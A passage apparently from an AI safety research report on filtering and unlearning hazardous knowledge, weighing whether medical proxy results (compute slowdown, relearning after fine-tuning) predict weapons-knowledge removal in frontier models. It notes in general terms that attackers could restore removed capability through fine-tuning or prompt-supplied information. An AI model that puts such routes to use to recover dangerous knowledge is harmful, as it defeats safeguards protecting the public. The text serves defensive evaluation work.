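The numerical results vary too much within medicine to justify applying them to weapons. The two medical studies found very different ratios for how much longer token removal lasts than document filtering, and testing weapons knowledge in a much larger model could raise or lower the ratio. The 7,000-fold compute slowdown is still useful for comparing filters on the same data and models, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much a filtered frontier model would know about a weapon.

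Trends are somewhat more informative than single values. If an effect grows steadily across several model sizes and in more than one domain, there is some reason to expect it to continue for a while. But one trend is not enough, because compute slowdown and the amount of training needed for relearning move in opposite directions. A developer who followed only compute slowdown would conclude that filtering was becoming safer, while one who followed only relearning would conclude the reverse.

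#### Assurance that the hazard is gone

No result on medicine can establish that a model cannot help with a biological weapon. The model might have learned how from text that the medical filter had no reason to catch, or by combining harmless facts. An attacker might restore the ability with further training or put the missing information into the prompt. To argue that a model cannot cause the harm, a developer has to test that model on the hazard itself, with the tools and documents an attacker could realistically use. Even if the model passes those tests, a more determined attacker might still succeed.

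A failure on a proxy is often more informative than a success. If a few steps of fine-tuning restore a model's knowledge of medicine, Spanish or biology after unlearning, the method has a weakness that will probably appear with a hazard too, unless some feature of the hazard prevents it. Proxy tests can therefore eliminate weak methods publicly and with little effort. Developers can then test the methods that pass privately on the hazard, and check directly how it differs from the proxy.
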